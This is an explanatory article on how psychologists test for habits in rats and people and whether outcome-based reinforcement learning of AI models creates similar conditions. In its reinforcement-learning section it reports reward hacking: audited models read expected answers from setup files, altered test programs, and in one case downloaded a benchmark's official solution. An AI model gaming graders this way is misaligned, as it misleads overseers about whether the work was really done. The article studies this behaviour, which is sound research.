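# Training conditions that produce habits in animals, and whether reinforcement learning of AI models shares them

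## What is a habit, and how is it told apart from goal-directed action?

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a learned action that a situation triggers and that is insensitive to the current value of its result. A goal-directed action changes when the value of its result changes, or when the action stops producing that result. A person who flicks the light switch on entering a room, knowing that the power is out, is acting from habit. Experimenters have studied both kinds of action mostly in rats that press levers for food, and have found training conditions that seem to promote habits, including long practice, rewards that depend on elapsed time, and training with one action at a time. It is still unclear which of these conditions also hold when developers train AI models on the outcomes of the models' attempts at tasks, and whether the trained models then behave as the rats do. A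 trained AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of numbers, that takes in text or other data and computes a probability for each thing it might output next. Outcome-based reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by scoring each attempt and making higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Any comparison needs a test for habit that does not rely on how an action looks. The standard one dates from 1981.

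### The devaluation test

Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, recount that much of early psychology treated behaviour as sensory input linked to movement. Under Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", a reward strengthens the connection between an animal's situation and the action it has just performed. On this view, a rat learns to press a lever when it sees it, but learns nothing about what pressing produces. Other psychologists, including Edward Tolman, held that animals act with purposes, so a rat presses because it expects food and wants it. Both views predict that a trained rat will keep pressing a lever that delivers food, so watching it press cannot show which view is right.

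Experiments of this kind start by training the animal to collect food from a tray. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) first gave rats 40 free sucrose pellets over about 40 minutes. Every press on a lever then earned a pellet, up to 20 pellets per lever, and after that only occasional presses did. Experimenters make rewards less frequent because pressing that has always been rewarded fades quickly once the rewards stop, leaving too little behaviour to measure in the test, according to the review *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues.

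Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then made the experimental group averse to the earned food and the control group averse to the free food. Finally, the rats were tested with the lever when pressing earned nothing. In both experiments, rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, credit this study with the first report of the effect. They add that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from injections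 of lithium chloride, a drug that makes rats ill.

The free food makes the comparison fair. Every rat had eaten both foods and learned to dislike one of them, and the groups differed in whether that food was the one they had earned by pressing the lever. A general loss of appetite should therefore have affected both groups alike. Later sessions, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

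Psychologists explain the result with two kinds of association. A response–outcome association links the press to the pellet. A stimulus–response association links the situation (the chamber, the sight of the lever) directly to the press, without involving the pellet. Because none of these rats had ever pressed the lever in training and received a pellet it disliked, the illness would not have changed a stimulus–response association, and the rats would have pressed as before. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now bad.

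This inference holds only because the lever delivered no food during the test, which psychologists call an extinction test. Had the lever delivered the disliked pellets, almost any rat would have looked goal-directed, because it could have learned during the test to press less without remembering what the lever used to produce. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point to studies in which rats with very long training ignored devaluation in an extinction test, yet quickly cut their pressing once it delivered the devalued food.

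Rats tested without food gradually stop pressing as they find that nothing comes. The gap between groups is often widest early in the test, so Watson and colleagues warn that a researcher who analyses a longer stretch is more likely to find no difference. The same rats can therefore be classed as goal-directed or habitual depending on the time window analysed.

Rats whose food has lost its value typically press the lever less but do not stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, draws the natural conclusion that habitual and goal-directed processes can guide the same action together. On this view, the goal-directed process causes the drop in pressing and the habitual process causes the presses that remain. "Habit" then names an influence on behaviour, and experimenters who call an action habitual mean that this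 influence dominates.

### Making sure the food has lost its value

Experimenters devalue food mainly by pairing it with illness, as Adams and Dickinson did, or by letting the animal eat its fill of it shortly before the test. Researchers who study habits mostly use illness. Watson and colleagues note that a full stomach may itself act as a change of situation and return an action to goal-directed control. Satiety can also make other foods less attractive.

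Whichever method they choose, experimenters need to compare the subjects with others for whom the food has kept its value, because pressing falls during an extinction test anyway. They also need to check that the subjects really refuse the devalued food. Turner and Balleine did both. After training, they gave 20 rats a dish of the pellets for 30 minutes on each of three days. Immediately after each session, ten rats received lithium chloride and ten received harmless salt water. By the third day the lithium group was eating far fewer pellets. The two groups pressed at similar rates in the extinction test, which researchers read as a sign of habit. In a further test, where presses earned pellets again, the lithium group pressed less and left more of its pellets uneaten, so the aversion was real and strong enough to reduce pressing. But the salt-water group had never been ill, and Turner and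 Balleine acknowledge that giving every rat lithium would control better for the effects of nausea itself. Adams and Dickinson had solved that problem four decades earlier by also giving their rats free food.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Food keeps its value in the second test, and the experimenter changes the contingency, the degree to which the outcome depends on the action. A common measure is the difference between two probabilities:

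ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

*Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* describes a task in which human volunteers press a space bar to fill a vase with flowers, and 60% of presses win 20 pence. At first, money comes only from pressing, so ΔP is 0.6. In a later block, free money also arrives with a probability of 30%, and ΔP falls to 0.3. Then free money arrives as often as earned money, and ΔP is zero. Presses still win money 60% of the time, but pressing no longer makes getting money more likely. A goal-directed person then presses less, while someone acting from habit keeps pressing because the situation is the same and rewards still follow presses.

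The animal versions of the test differ. In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, mice first earned pellets by poking their noses into a hole. The next day, pellets arrived free at the rate the mice had earned them the day before, and poking had no effect. Experimenters interpreted a drop in poking as goal-directed behavior and an unchanged rate of poking as habit. *The three principles of action* mentions a harsher variant in which pressing a lever stops the food from coming.

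Free food could reduce pressing just by filling the animal up. *Controlling one's world*, a study of the prefrontal cortex in primates, controls for this with two juices. In one session, the free juice is the same as the juice the animal earns, which weakens the link between action and outcome. In the other, the free juice is different, which should be about as filling but does not weaken the link. The animal counts as sensitive to contingency only if its responding drops more in the first session than in the second.

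Balleine and Dezfouli call an action goal-directed only if it passes both tests, because a third kind of behaviour, the conditioned reflex, can pass the devaluation test. Reflexes such as salivating at a bell that announces food often weaken when the food loses its value, but they are generally insensitive to whether the animal's own action brings the food. In practice, according to Watson and colleagues, most habit research relies on devaluation alone.

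### Habit as the absence of an effect

Both tests can give positive evidence that an action is goal-directed, but their only evidence for habit is the lack of a difference between groups. Balleine and Dezfouli object that calling such an action a habit amounts to "asserting the null hypothesis", which means concluding that no difference exists because the experiment found no reliable one. Small experiments often miss real differences. With ten animals in each of two groups, a conventional significance test detects a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians call large, only about four times in ten. The other six times, a goal-directed action would look like a habit. A subject may also fail to adjust because it is confused, has forgotten what the action produced, or is trying things out after noticing that the rewards have stopped.

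The devaluation itself may also have failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in people. Earlier studies had trained volunteers to press keys for snacks and then fed them one of the snacks until they were full. In one of these, by Pool and colleagues, about two thirds of participants kept pressing roughly equally for both snacks. But the volunteers knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, and some may have wanted it for later. The 2026 study replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that stood for money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly pressed less for the devalued item. Most of the other 36 also adjusted, but by less. As a group, the 36 rated the devalued item as more pleasant than the 71 did, and some of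 them had apparently misunderstood the instruction.

Across all participants, the better the devaluation had worked, judging by these ratings, the more the pressing changed (a rank correlation of 0.32). The team found the same relation in an exploratory reanalysis of data from Pool and colleagues (0.20) and from a similar study by Gera and colleagues (0.28). These modest correlations make it likely that some apparent habits in people were failed devaluations, but they don't show that all of them were. An experimenter who tells an AI model that the scoring of its work has changed needs an equivalent check, such as asking the model to state the new rule.

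A goal-directed action can also be mistaken for a habit. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium immediately after the one session with sugar, and eight received it six hours later, too late to spoil the taste. In the extinction test, the first group performed less of the second action, the one closest to the sugar, but just as much of the first. By the usual reading, the first action was a habit. In a second experiment, every rat received lithium immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats did reduce the first action. It had been sensitive to the sugar's value, but the rats had to taste the sugar again to learn that its value had changed.

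### Looking for positive signs of habit

Several researchers have therefore looked for features that distinguish habits from other actions. Smith and Graybiel list candidates including faster starts, more uniform movements, fewer pauses at decision points and indifference to negative feedback. They concede that these measures do not show what strategy produces the behaviour, and a skilled goal-directed action can also be fast and uniform. Balleine and Dezfouli instead favour chunking, in which separate movements become one sequence that runs as a unit. A goal selects the sequence, but its steps then run without evaluation, as when a driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's ends up at work.

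Turner and Balleine looked for direct evidence of the stimulus–response association. They gave rats two levers and two signals, a steady light with background noise and a flashing light with a clicker. One lever earned sucrose pellets during the first signal, and the other earned the same pellets during the second. In the extinction test, the rats pressed the lever that matched the signal far more than the other, and rats with an aversion to the pellets did so as much as those without. Confused or forgetful rats would not have kept choosing the right lever. But goal-directed rats might have, if they remembered which lever worked during which signal, so the case for habit still depends on devaluation having had no effect.

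A second experiment, with 23 rats, makes that missing effect more convincing. Turner and Balleine changed the training for only one of the signals. In the test, devaluation reduced pressing under that signal and had no detectable effect under the other. The same rats, with the same aversion, produced both results in one session, whereas a failed devaluation would have left pressing unchanged under both signals. Turner and Balleine note that lithium spoils the taste of a pellet, but a rat may press because pellets relieve hunger, so continued pressing could still be goal-directed. The fall in pressing under one signal suggests that taste mattered to these rats at least part of the time.

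## How does outcome-based reinforcement learning train an AI model?

A rat learns about its lever mostly from the pellets that follow its presses, but a language model has learned a great deal before it receives its first reward. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a network that can already write programs and answer questions.

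### One training step

Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a program. The model receives the task as text and produces its attempt one token at a time. An attempt can include reasoning, commands for a computer and a final answer. When a command runs, its output is added to the text, and the model continues from there. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens based on all the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This mapping from situations (the text so far) to probabilities of actions (the next token) is the model's policy. Because the draws are random, eight attempts by the same model at the same bug will usually differ.

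A grader then scores each attempt by its result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-documented early case, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, the grader ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as graders for these tasks because models in training tend to find answers that such graders overrate. The *K2-Horizon* team, writing almost two years later, did use a language model to judge whether submitted answers to search tasks matched the correct ones. For tasks that involved operating other software, the score combined automatic checks on the final state of a database with a language model's judgements, so an attempt could earn partial reward.

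Finally, the training software adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to make attempts like the better ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with other tasks. DeepSeek's first reasoning model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Recent training covers more kinds of work and much longer attempts. The *K2-Horizon* team trained its largest model on search, office documents, software tools, scientific reasoning and instruction following, with 8 to 128 attempts per task. By the end of the office-document training, the average attempt was about 36,000 tokens long. *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, describes reinforcement learning on tasks up to a million tokens long.

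### How the scores change the weights

DeepSeek and the K2 Team used versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The companies behind the strongest models publish little about their update rules, so it is uncertain how closely they follow GRPO.

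GRPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients. In its basic form, the change in the weights after one group of attempts is:

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of attempt i, given the task and all earlier text)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step, G for the number of attempts in the group, and π for the probability that the model gave to a token. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. The advantage, Aᵢ, determines how strongly to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. In its simplest form, which Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the mean reward of its group:

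Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

If three of eight attempts at the bug pass the tests and earn 1, and the other five fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failing attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The update makes the three passing attempts more likely and the five failing ones less likely.

Without subtracting the group mean, each passing attempt would count for 1 and each failure for 0, and a success on a trivial task would be reinforced as strongly as a success on a difficult one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the group mean corrects for difficulty because every attempt in the group had the same task. Older methods trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO does not need one. Subtracting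 the mean does not change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to one, so a push that makes them all more likely by the same amount cancels out.

The value of a success thus depends on the other attempts in its group, whereas a rat gets the same size pellet however well it has been doing. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the weights, which matters for any comparison with long practice in animals. *K2-Horizon* discards such groups.

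Both DeepSeek and the K2 Team also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantages become +1.29 and −0.77. The division matters most when nearly all attempts in a group get the same result. If seven of eight attempts pass, the single failure has an advantage of −0.875 without the division and −2.65 with it.

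### Credit for every token

Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. In the version of GRPO used in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), this includes the reasoning and commands as well as the final answer. *K2-Horizon* excludes text from the computer or a simulated user, since the model did not write it. It also divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length, so that long attempts do not count for more than short ones.

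This is a crude way to assign credit. Suppose four of the eight attempts at the bug read the error message before changing anything, and all three successes are among them. The advantages of those four attempts add up to +1.5, and those of the other four to −1.5, so the model becomes more likely to read error messages first. Now suppose a different set of four attempts opened by restating the task, and two of them happened to pass. Restating the task gets a total of +0.5, although it did nothing to repair the bug. Over many groups, such accidents should mostly cancel, while reading the error message continues to receive credit. But a useless step that regularly accompanies a useful one will also keep receiving credit. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, says that the shared value makes it "extremely difficult" to attribute credit to specific tokens.

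The training rule resembles Thorndike's law of effect in that no term in it represents what the action produced. Even so, the trained network may well predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to choose, if attempts that do so score better.

### Three things that "outcome" could mean

In the experiments with rats, the outcome is a pellet, which strengthens the press and is also what the rat eats. For an AI model these roles are separate, and "outcome" could mean the reward number, the task result or what the user wanted. The reward number is the score used in the formula. The task result is what the attempt leaves behind, such as a program that passes its tests. The user presumably wanted a program that works, including in cases the tests don't cover.

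The task result is the closest counterpart of the food pellet, because the action produces it and the model could learn to expect it from the action. The reward number is more like whatever happens in a rat's brain to strengthen lever pressing.

The reward can change without an equal change in the task result. During training on office documents, *K2-Horizon* subtracted points from attempts that contained faulty or repeated commands. The score after these penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the score for the documents alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the improvement in reward came from avoiding penalties. DeepSeek's reward similarly included points for putting the reasoning between the required markers, which does not affect whether the answer is right.

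The task result can also differ from what the user wanted. After training, the *K2-Horizon* team tested its largest model eight times on each of 89 computer tasks, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A second language model reviewed those 500 and judged that in 24 (4.8%) the model had exploited something in its surroundings, for example by reading an expected answer in a setup file or altering a program that the tests ran. These were test runs, which earned no reward. But the team reports that an access token in its sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models work on their tasks, at first also gave access to the team's private files, where models could find solutions.

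*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a stand-in "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward, which is a demanding standard. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) attributes part of the problem to reward functions that mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Penalties for faulty commands are an example, since people want correct commands only as a means to other goals.

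An experimenter could run a devaluation test on a model in three ways. They could tell the model that the grader now penalises programs that pass the tests, change the task so that passing the tests no longer achieves anything, or have the user say they no longer need the program. A model might adjust to one of these changes and ignore another.

### Does a policy trained on reward pursue reward?

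In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained policy is trying to get reward. The assumption comes naturally because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. In the update above, the reward enters only through the advantage, which the training software computes after the attempt is over, so the policy need not receive the reward as an input. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action.

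Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot's network. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen that processing. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because no update has strengthened an interest in the button.

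Turner argues that selecting for policies that score highly need not produce one that pursues the score, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals whose main aim is to pass on their genes.

His argument is about what a policy pursues and leaves open whether the policy acts from habit. Some of the processing he describes looks like a stimulus–response association, such as grabbing rubbish whenever it appears in the centre of view. Elsewhere in the essay, the robot chooses actions because they will lead to a future in which the rubbish is gone, which is goal-directed action with the task result as the goal. Neither robot pursues the reward number, but only the second would stop collecting rubbish if it learned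 that the bin had a hole in it.

The argument is weaker for language models, as Turner has since acknowledged. The robot starts without any notion of reward, but a language model's pretraining text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and discussions of how models exploit their graders. The model can therefore produce reasoning about its grader before it has received any reward. If one of eight attempts includes a guess about what the hidden tests check, and the guess helps that attempt pass, the update makes such guesses more likely by the mechanism Turner described. These guesses help more when the grader often accepts something other than a real solution. If only a real solution can pass, guessing about the tests has little advantage over honest work on the task.

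One attempt that the *K2-Horizon* audit flagged contains reasoning of this kind. The model had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found the benchmark's official solution online, and it preferred to use the downloaded files to carry out a real recovery because this would be "robust against any verifier variant". The model was plainly taking the grader into account, but it may have done so to complete the task. A single attempt by a finished model also cannot show that reinforcement learning was responsible, since the model could have learned to reason like this from text. Experiments that change what a model believes about its reward while keeping the task the same provide better evidence.

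### Fixed weights after training

A model's weights normally stop changing before the public uses it, and they stay the same until the developer releases a new version. According to the *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, users often get the model as it is when reinforcement learning ends. The *K2-Horizon* team, however, continued training after reinforcement learning. It merged five separately trained specialists into one model and then trained it further on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. A released model's behaviour can therefore come from imitation as well as from reward.

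Once the model is in use, its successes and failures no longer update it. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that people, by contrast, keep learning from feedback while they act.

A deployed model, like a rat in an extinction test, receives no reward. But the absence of reward does not change the model's weights, so the tendencies it learned in training do not fade as the rat's lever pressing does. Experimenters can therefore test the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment of its training, thousands of times from an identical starting point, and the result does not depend on how much of the test they analyse.

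Deployment also differs from an extinction test because it removes only the reward number, and the model still sees the results of its task. A model that has edited a program can run the tests, and if they fail, the failure message becomes part of the text that determines its next action. The model can therefore change course within a conversation even though its weights are fixed, but the change does not carry over to the next conversation unless the developer has given the model some form of memory. To reproduce the extinction test fully, an experimenter would also have to withhold the task results, for instance by recording only the first action the model chooses.

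## Does more practice turn an action into a habit?

Developers can have a model attempt tasks millions of times, which is far more practice than a rat gets with a lever. Psychologists have long held that practice turns actions into habits. Adams, who developed the devaluation test with Dickinson, published the classic evidence in 1982. He let some rats earn 100 food pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500. He then made the pellets unattractive to some rats in each group by pairing them with illness. In a later test where pressing earned no pellets, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less if their pellets had been paired with illness than if the pellets had kept their value. The rats that had earned 500 showed no such drop.

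De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) give the usual explanation in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A rat first presses a lever because it wants the food, but each rewarded press also strengthens the stimulus–response association, which eventually controls the behavior.

### More presses also mean more pellets

A rat that has earned 500 pellets has pressed more than a rat that has earned 100, but it has also eaten more pellets while hungry. In 1995 Dickinson and colleagues separated these two effects by changing the rats' hunger rather than the food. The rats learned to press while hungry and took the extinction test after eating normally. Rats tested this way usually press as much as hungry rats do, unless they have already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry and learned that the pellets are worth less to them in that state.

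This experience reduced the rats' pressing after moderate training but had no effect after longer training, as if the pressing had become a habit. However, a second experiment traced the change to the larger number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to their extra practice at pressing. In a third, the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more of the pellets on a full stomach, and the rats then pressed less.

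The overtrained rats had probably formed a firm estimate of how good the pellets were and needed more evidence to revise it. An action that depends on an outdated estimate of its outcome is still goal-directed. This may not explain Adams's result, because illness teaches a rat more about a food than eating it on a full stomach does. But it means that long training can produce insensitivity without strengthening a habit.

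Other researchers have also seen rodents lose sensitivity to reward value with training. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice on two levers that earned different rewards, then devalued one. Mice with extensive practice no longer adjusted their behaviour. *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control* describes a similar loss of sensitivity in rats that had practised judging whether a signal lasted two or eight seconds, with a separate lever and food for each answer. Both tasks offered two actions, which seems to protect goal-directed control in other experiments.

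Insensitivity to a reward's value can also come before sensitivity, contrary to the order that Adams's result suggests. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats pressed for rewards that depended on elapsed time. Rats with two or eight training sessions did not detectably adjust when they had just filled up on the food they were pressing for. Rats with 16 sessions pressed less for it, but this sensitivity disappeared with extended training. Two sessions are too few for overtraining, so the early insensitivity must have another cause. Perhaps the rats had not yet learned well enough what pressing produced.

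### Rats that kept adjusting

Some rats have practised much longer than Adams's and still responded to devaluation. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task* (2019), Garr and Delamater gave rats two levers, and only one sequence, left then right, earned a pellet. Twenty-eight rats trained for 20 daily sessions and 27 trained for 60. A session ended after 50 pellets or 30 minutes, so a rat in the longer group could earn up to 3,000 pellets, six times as many as Adams's longer-trained rats. By the end, the 60-day rats chose the correct sequence more often, completed more of them per minute and were more consistent in how quickly they began.

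Before each test, a rat could eat freely for an hour, either the pellets it had been earning or a different kind. Rats in both groups performed fewer left–right sequences after filling up on the pellets they had been earning, while the unrewarded sequences did not change. Judging by the test statistics, the drop was somewhat smaller in the 60-day group, but Garr and Delamater did not compare the two drops directly. The extra practice may therefore have weakened goal-directed control a little, but the 60-day rats still clearly had it.

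Balleine and Dezfouli proposed that practice joins separate movements into a single unit. If so, devaluation should make a well-practised rat slower to start the sequence of presses but no slower to finish it. The 20-day rats behaved this way, but the 60-day rats started about as promptly as before and then hesitated before the second press, the one closest to the food.

Garr and colleagues reported a stronger contrary result in 2021. They trained rats on ratio schedules, which give a reward after some number of responses, and the rats' goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. This is plausible because each rewarded press also gives the rat another chance to learn what pressing produces.

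In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022) expected habits to form because many theories of addiction predict them. Their 47 rats pressed a lever for small drinks of alcohol, at an average of three presses per drink. The team tested the same rats after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Each test followed 45 minutes of free access to either alcohol or weak sugar water. At both stages, rats pressed much less after alcohol than after sugar water, and the difference was not detectably smaller at the second stage. With training, some rats became less sensitive to the free alcohol and others became more sensitive.

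Alcohol could also reduce pressing by making a rat drowsy. Smeets and colleagues repeated the test with a drink of half the strength and saw a comparable drop, which makes drowsiness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The experiment shows that a large effect of devaluation can survive 100 sessions. However, they did not test any rats early in training, so sensitivity may already have fallen by session 50.

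### One day or three days of practice in people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) provided the first good evidence that practice produces habits in people. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn chocolates and corn chips. A picture on the screen showed which snack was on offer and which button to press. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and the next press collected it. Sixteen people did two eight-minute sessions on one day. Another sixteen did four sessions on each of three days, six times as much practice. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and took a three-minute extinction test.

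The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. The three-day group, 15 people after the team excluded one outlier, pressed about equally for both snacks. If practice had no effect, a difference between the groups at least this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.009. The groups had pressed at similar rates before the devaluation, and both rated the devalued snack as much less pleasant afterwards, so neither fatigue nor a weaker devaluation explains the result, though it comes from only 31 people.

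Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments comparing shorter with longer practice to find a reliable way to produce habits in the laboratory.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter practice | Longer practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a mild electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 trials, or 96 over two days |
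| Coins worth points | 43 (each did both) | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials over three days |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses in one day | about 8,600 presses over three days |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks of 20 seconds | 96 blocks over three days |

In the first two experiments, the team removed the value of responding by disconnecting the electrode on one wrist or taking out one earpiece. In the third, they announced a "stock market crash" after which some coins subtracted points. The last two experiments repeated the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues as closely as possible, outside a scanner.

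Longer practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the fall did not differ reliably between the groups.

The five failures are not equally informative. For four of them, de Wit and colleagues report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. In the coin and New York experiments, the data were about four times as probable if practice made no difference to sensitivity, which is moderate evidence against an effect. In the shock experiment, the ratio was below two. The noise data slightly favored an effect, although the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. Thirty-three trials in one sitting is also not much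 practice. The shock and noise experiments therefore provide little evidence about long training, and the coin and snack experiments matter more.

*Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels* (2022) was a larger replication and a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the team collected the data. It used the same snack task with 61 people who trained for one day and 62 who trained for three. The team could not show that longer training produced habits. The three replications of the snack task tested 238 people in total, nearly eight times as many as the original analysis. The original difference probably either arose by chance or depended on some detail that nobody has identified.

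Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, tested the question in four laboratories with an analysis planned in advance. They too found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people under little emotional stress became more habitual with practice, while stressed people were already insensitive to the outcome's value after moderate training. Searching for subgroups after a null result often produces such patterns, so this one needs to be tested again with new data.

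Pool and colleagues also offered a ceiling explanation. Most of their participants ignored the devaluation, and if people already do so after little training, further training can hardly make a difference. In the experiment with diamonds and gold bars by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, most participants did adjust to the devaluation, so more practice could have made them much less flexible, but it had no detectable effect.

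*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a contingency test instead of devaluation, but this test also did not reveal a habit after three days of training. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports that, in an avoidance task, five times as many training trials, all in one session, did not increase habitual responding.

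Laboratory practice may be too short and too concentrated to produce habits in people, who form everyday habits over weeks or months, in familiar surroundings and a few repetitions at a time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) makes this argument and describes a smartphone task that people could do whenever they liked. Longer training on this task made people less sensitive to devaluation. This is the best recent evidence that practice can produce an ordinary, visible habit in people, but one success after so many failures needs replication. The study also changed the setting and spacing of practice, among other things, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of repetitions.

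### Habits that deliberation hides

Practice may also have built habits in these experiments that the tests missed. Under this proposal, a practised response is ready very soon after the signal appears. Deliberation takes longer, but it usually finishes before the person moves and replaces the practised response with the appropriate one. An experimenter who gives people time to think will then see only goal-directed behaviour. If the proposal is right, people who have to act early should give the practised response, and should do so more often after more practice.

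Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this with a task in which people pressed a particular key for each of four symbols. After four days of practice, they made fewer errors and their reaction times varied less. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and participants learned the new arrangement. When they could take their time to respond, they performed as well with it as with the old one.

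In the last stage, participants could no longer choose when to respond. They heard four beeps, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol could appear at any point during the beeps, so they had between 0 and 1.2 seconds to prepare. With very little time, they could only guess. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during practice, even though they knew the new one. With more time, they pressed the new key.

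This test differs from devaluation because the participants still wanted to be right, but the old key no longer produced a right answer. If the old response persists, it is insensitive to a change in what the action achieves, which fits the definition of a habit. That persistence does not show that people would keep working for something they no longer want.

*Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (Oh and Collins, 2025) describes two further findings that favour the hidden-habit account. In the swapped-key task, people who had practised for several days slipped towards the old response more often than people with minimal practice, mainly when they had less than 600 milliseconds to respond. In a 2020 devaluation experiment by Luque and colleagues, people took longer to respond correctly to devalued signals as training continued over several days. They still made the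 right choice, but on this account they had to override the habit first.

De Wit and colleagues had also used time pressure in their coin experiment, showing each signal for only one second, and practice made no difference. One second may have been too long, since the old responses in the swapped-key task peaked well before that.

Oh and Collins tried to reveal habits without forcing anyone to respond early. Students steered an avatar through a maze, learning by trial and error which of six keys to press at each place. One group did 200 trials with an orange avatar and the other did 600. Both then learned a second set of rules for a blue avatar, which reversed the correct keys for two arms of the maze. In the test, the avatar's colour varied randomly from trial to trial. The colour appeared only at the start of each trial, so students had to remember it until they reached an arm of the maze.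 There they had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked.

A slip was a press on the key that would have been correct for the other colour. Since some slips are just random errors, Oh and Collins subtracted an estimate of these and calculated

habit index = (S_blue − R_blue/2) − (S_orange − R_orange/2)

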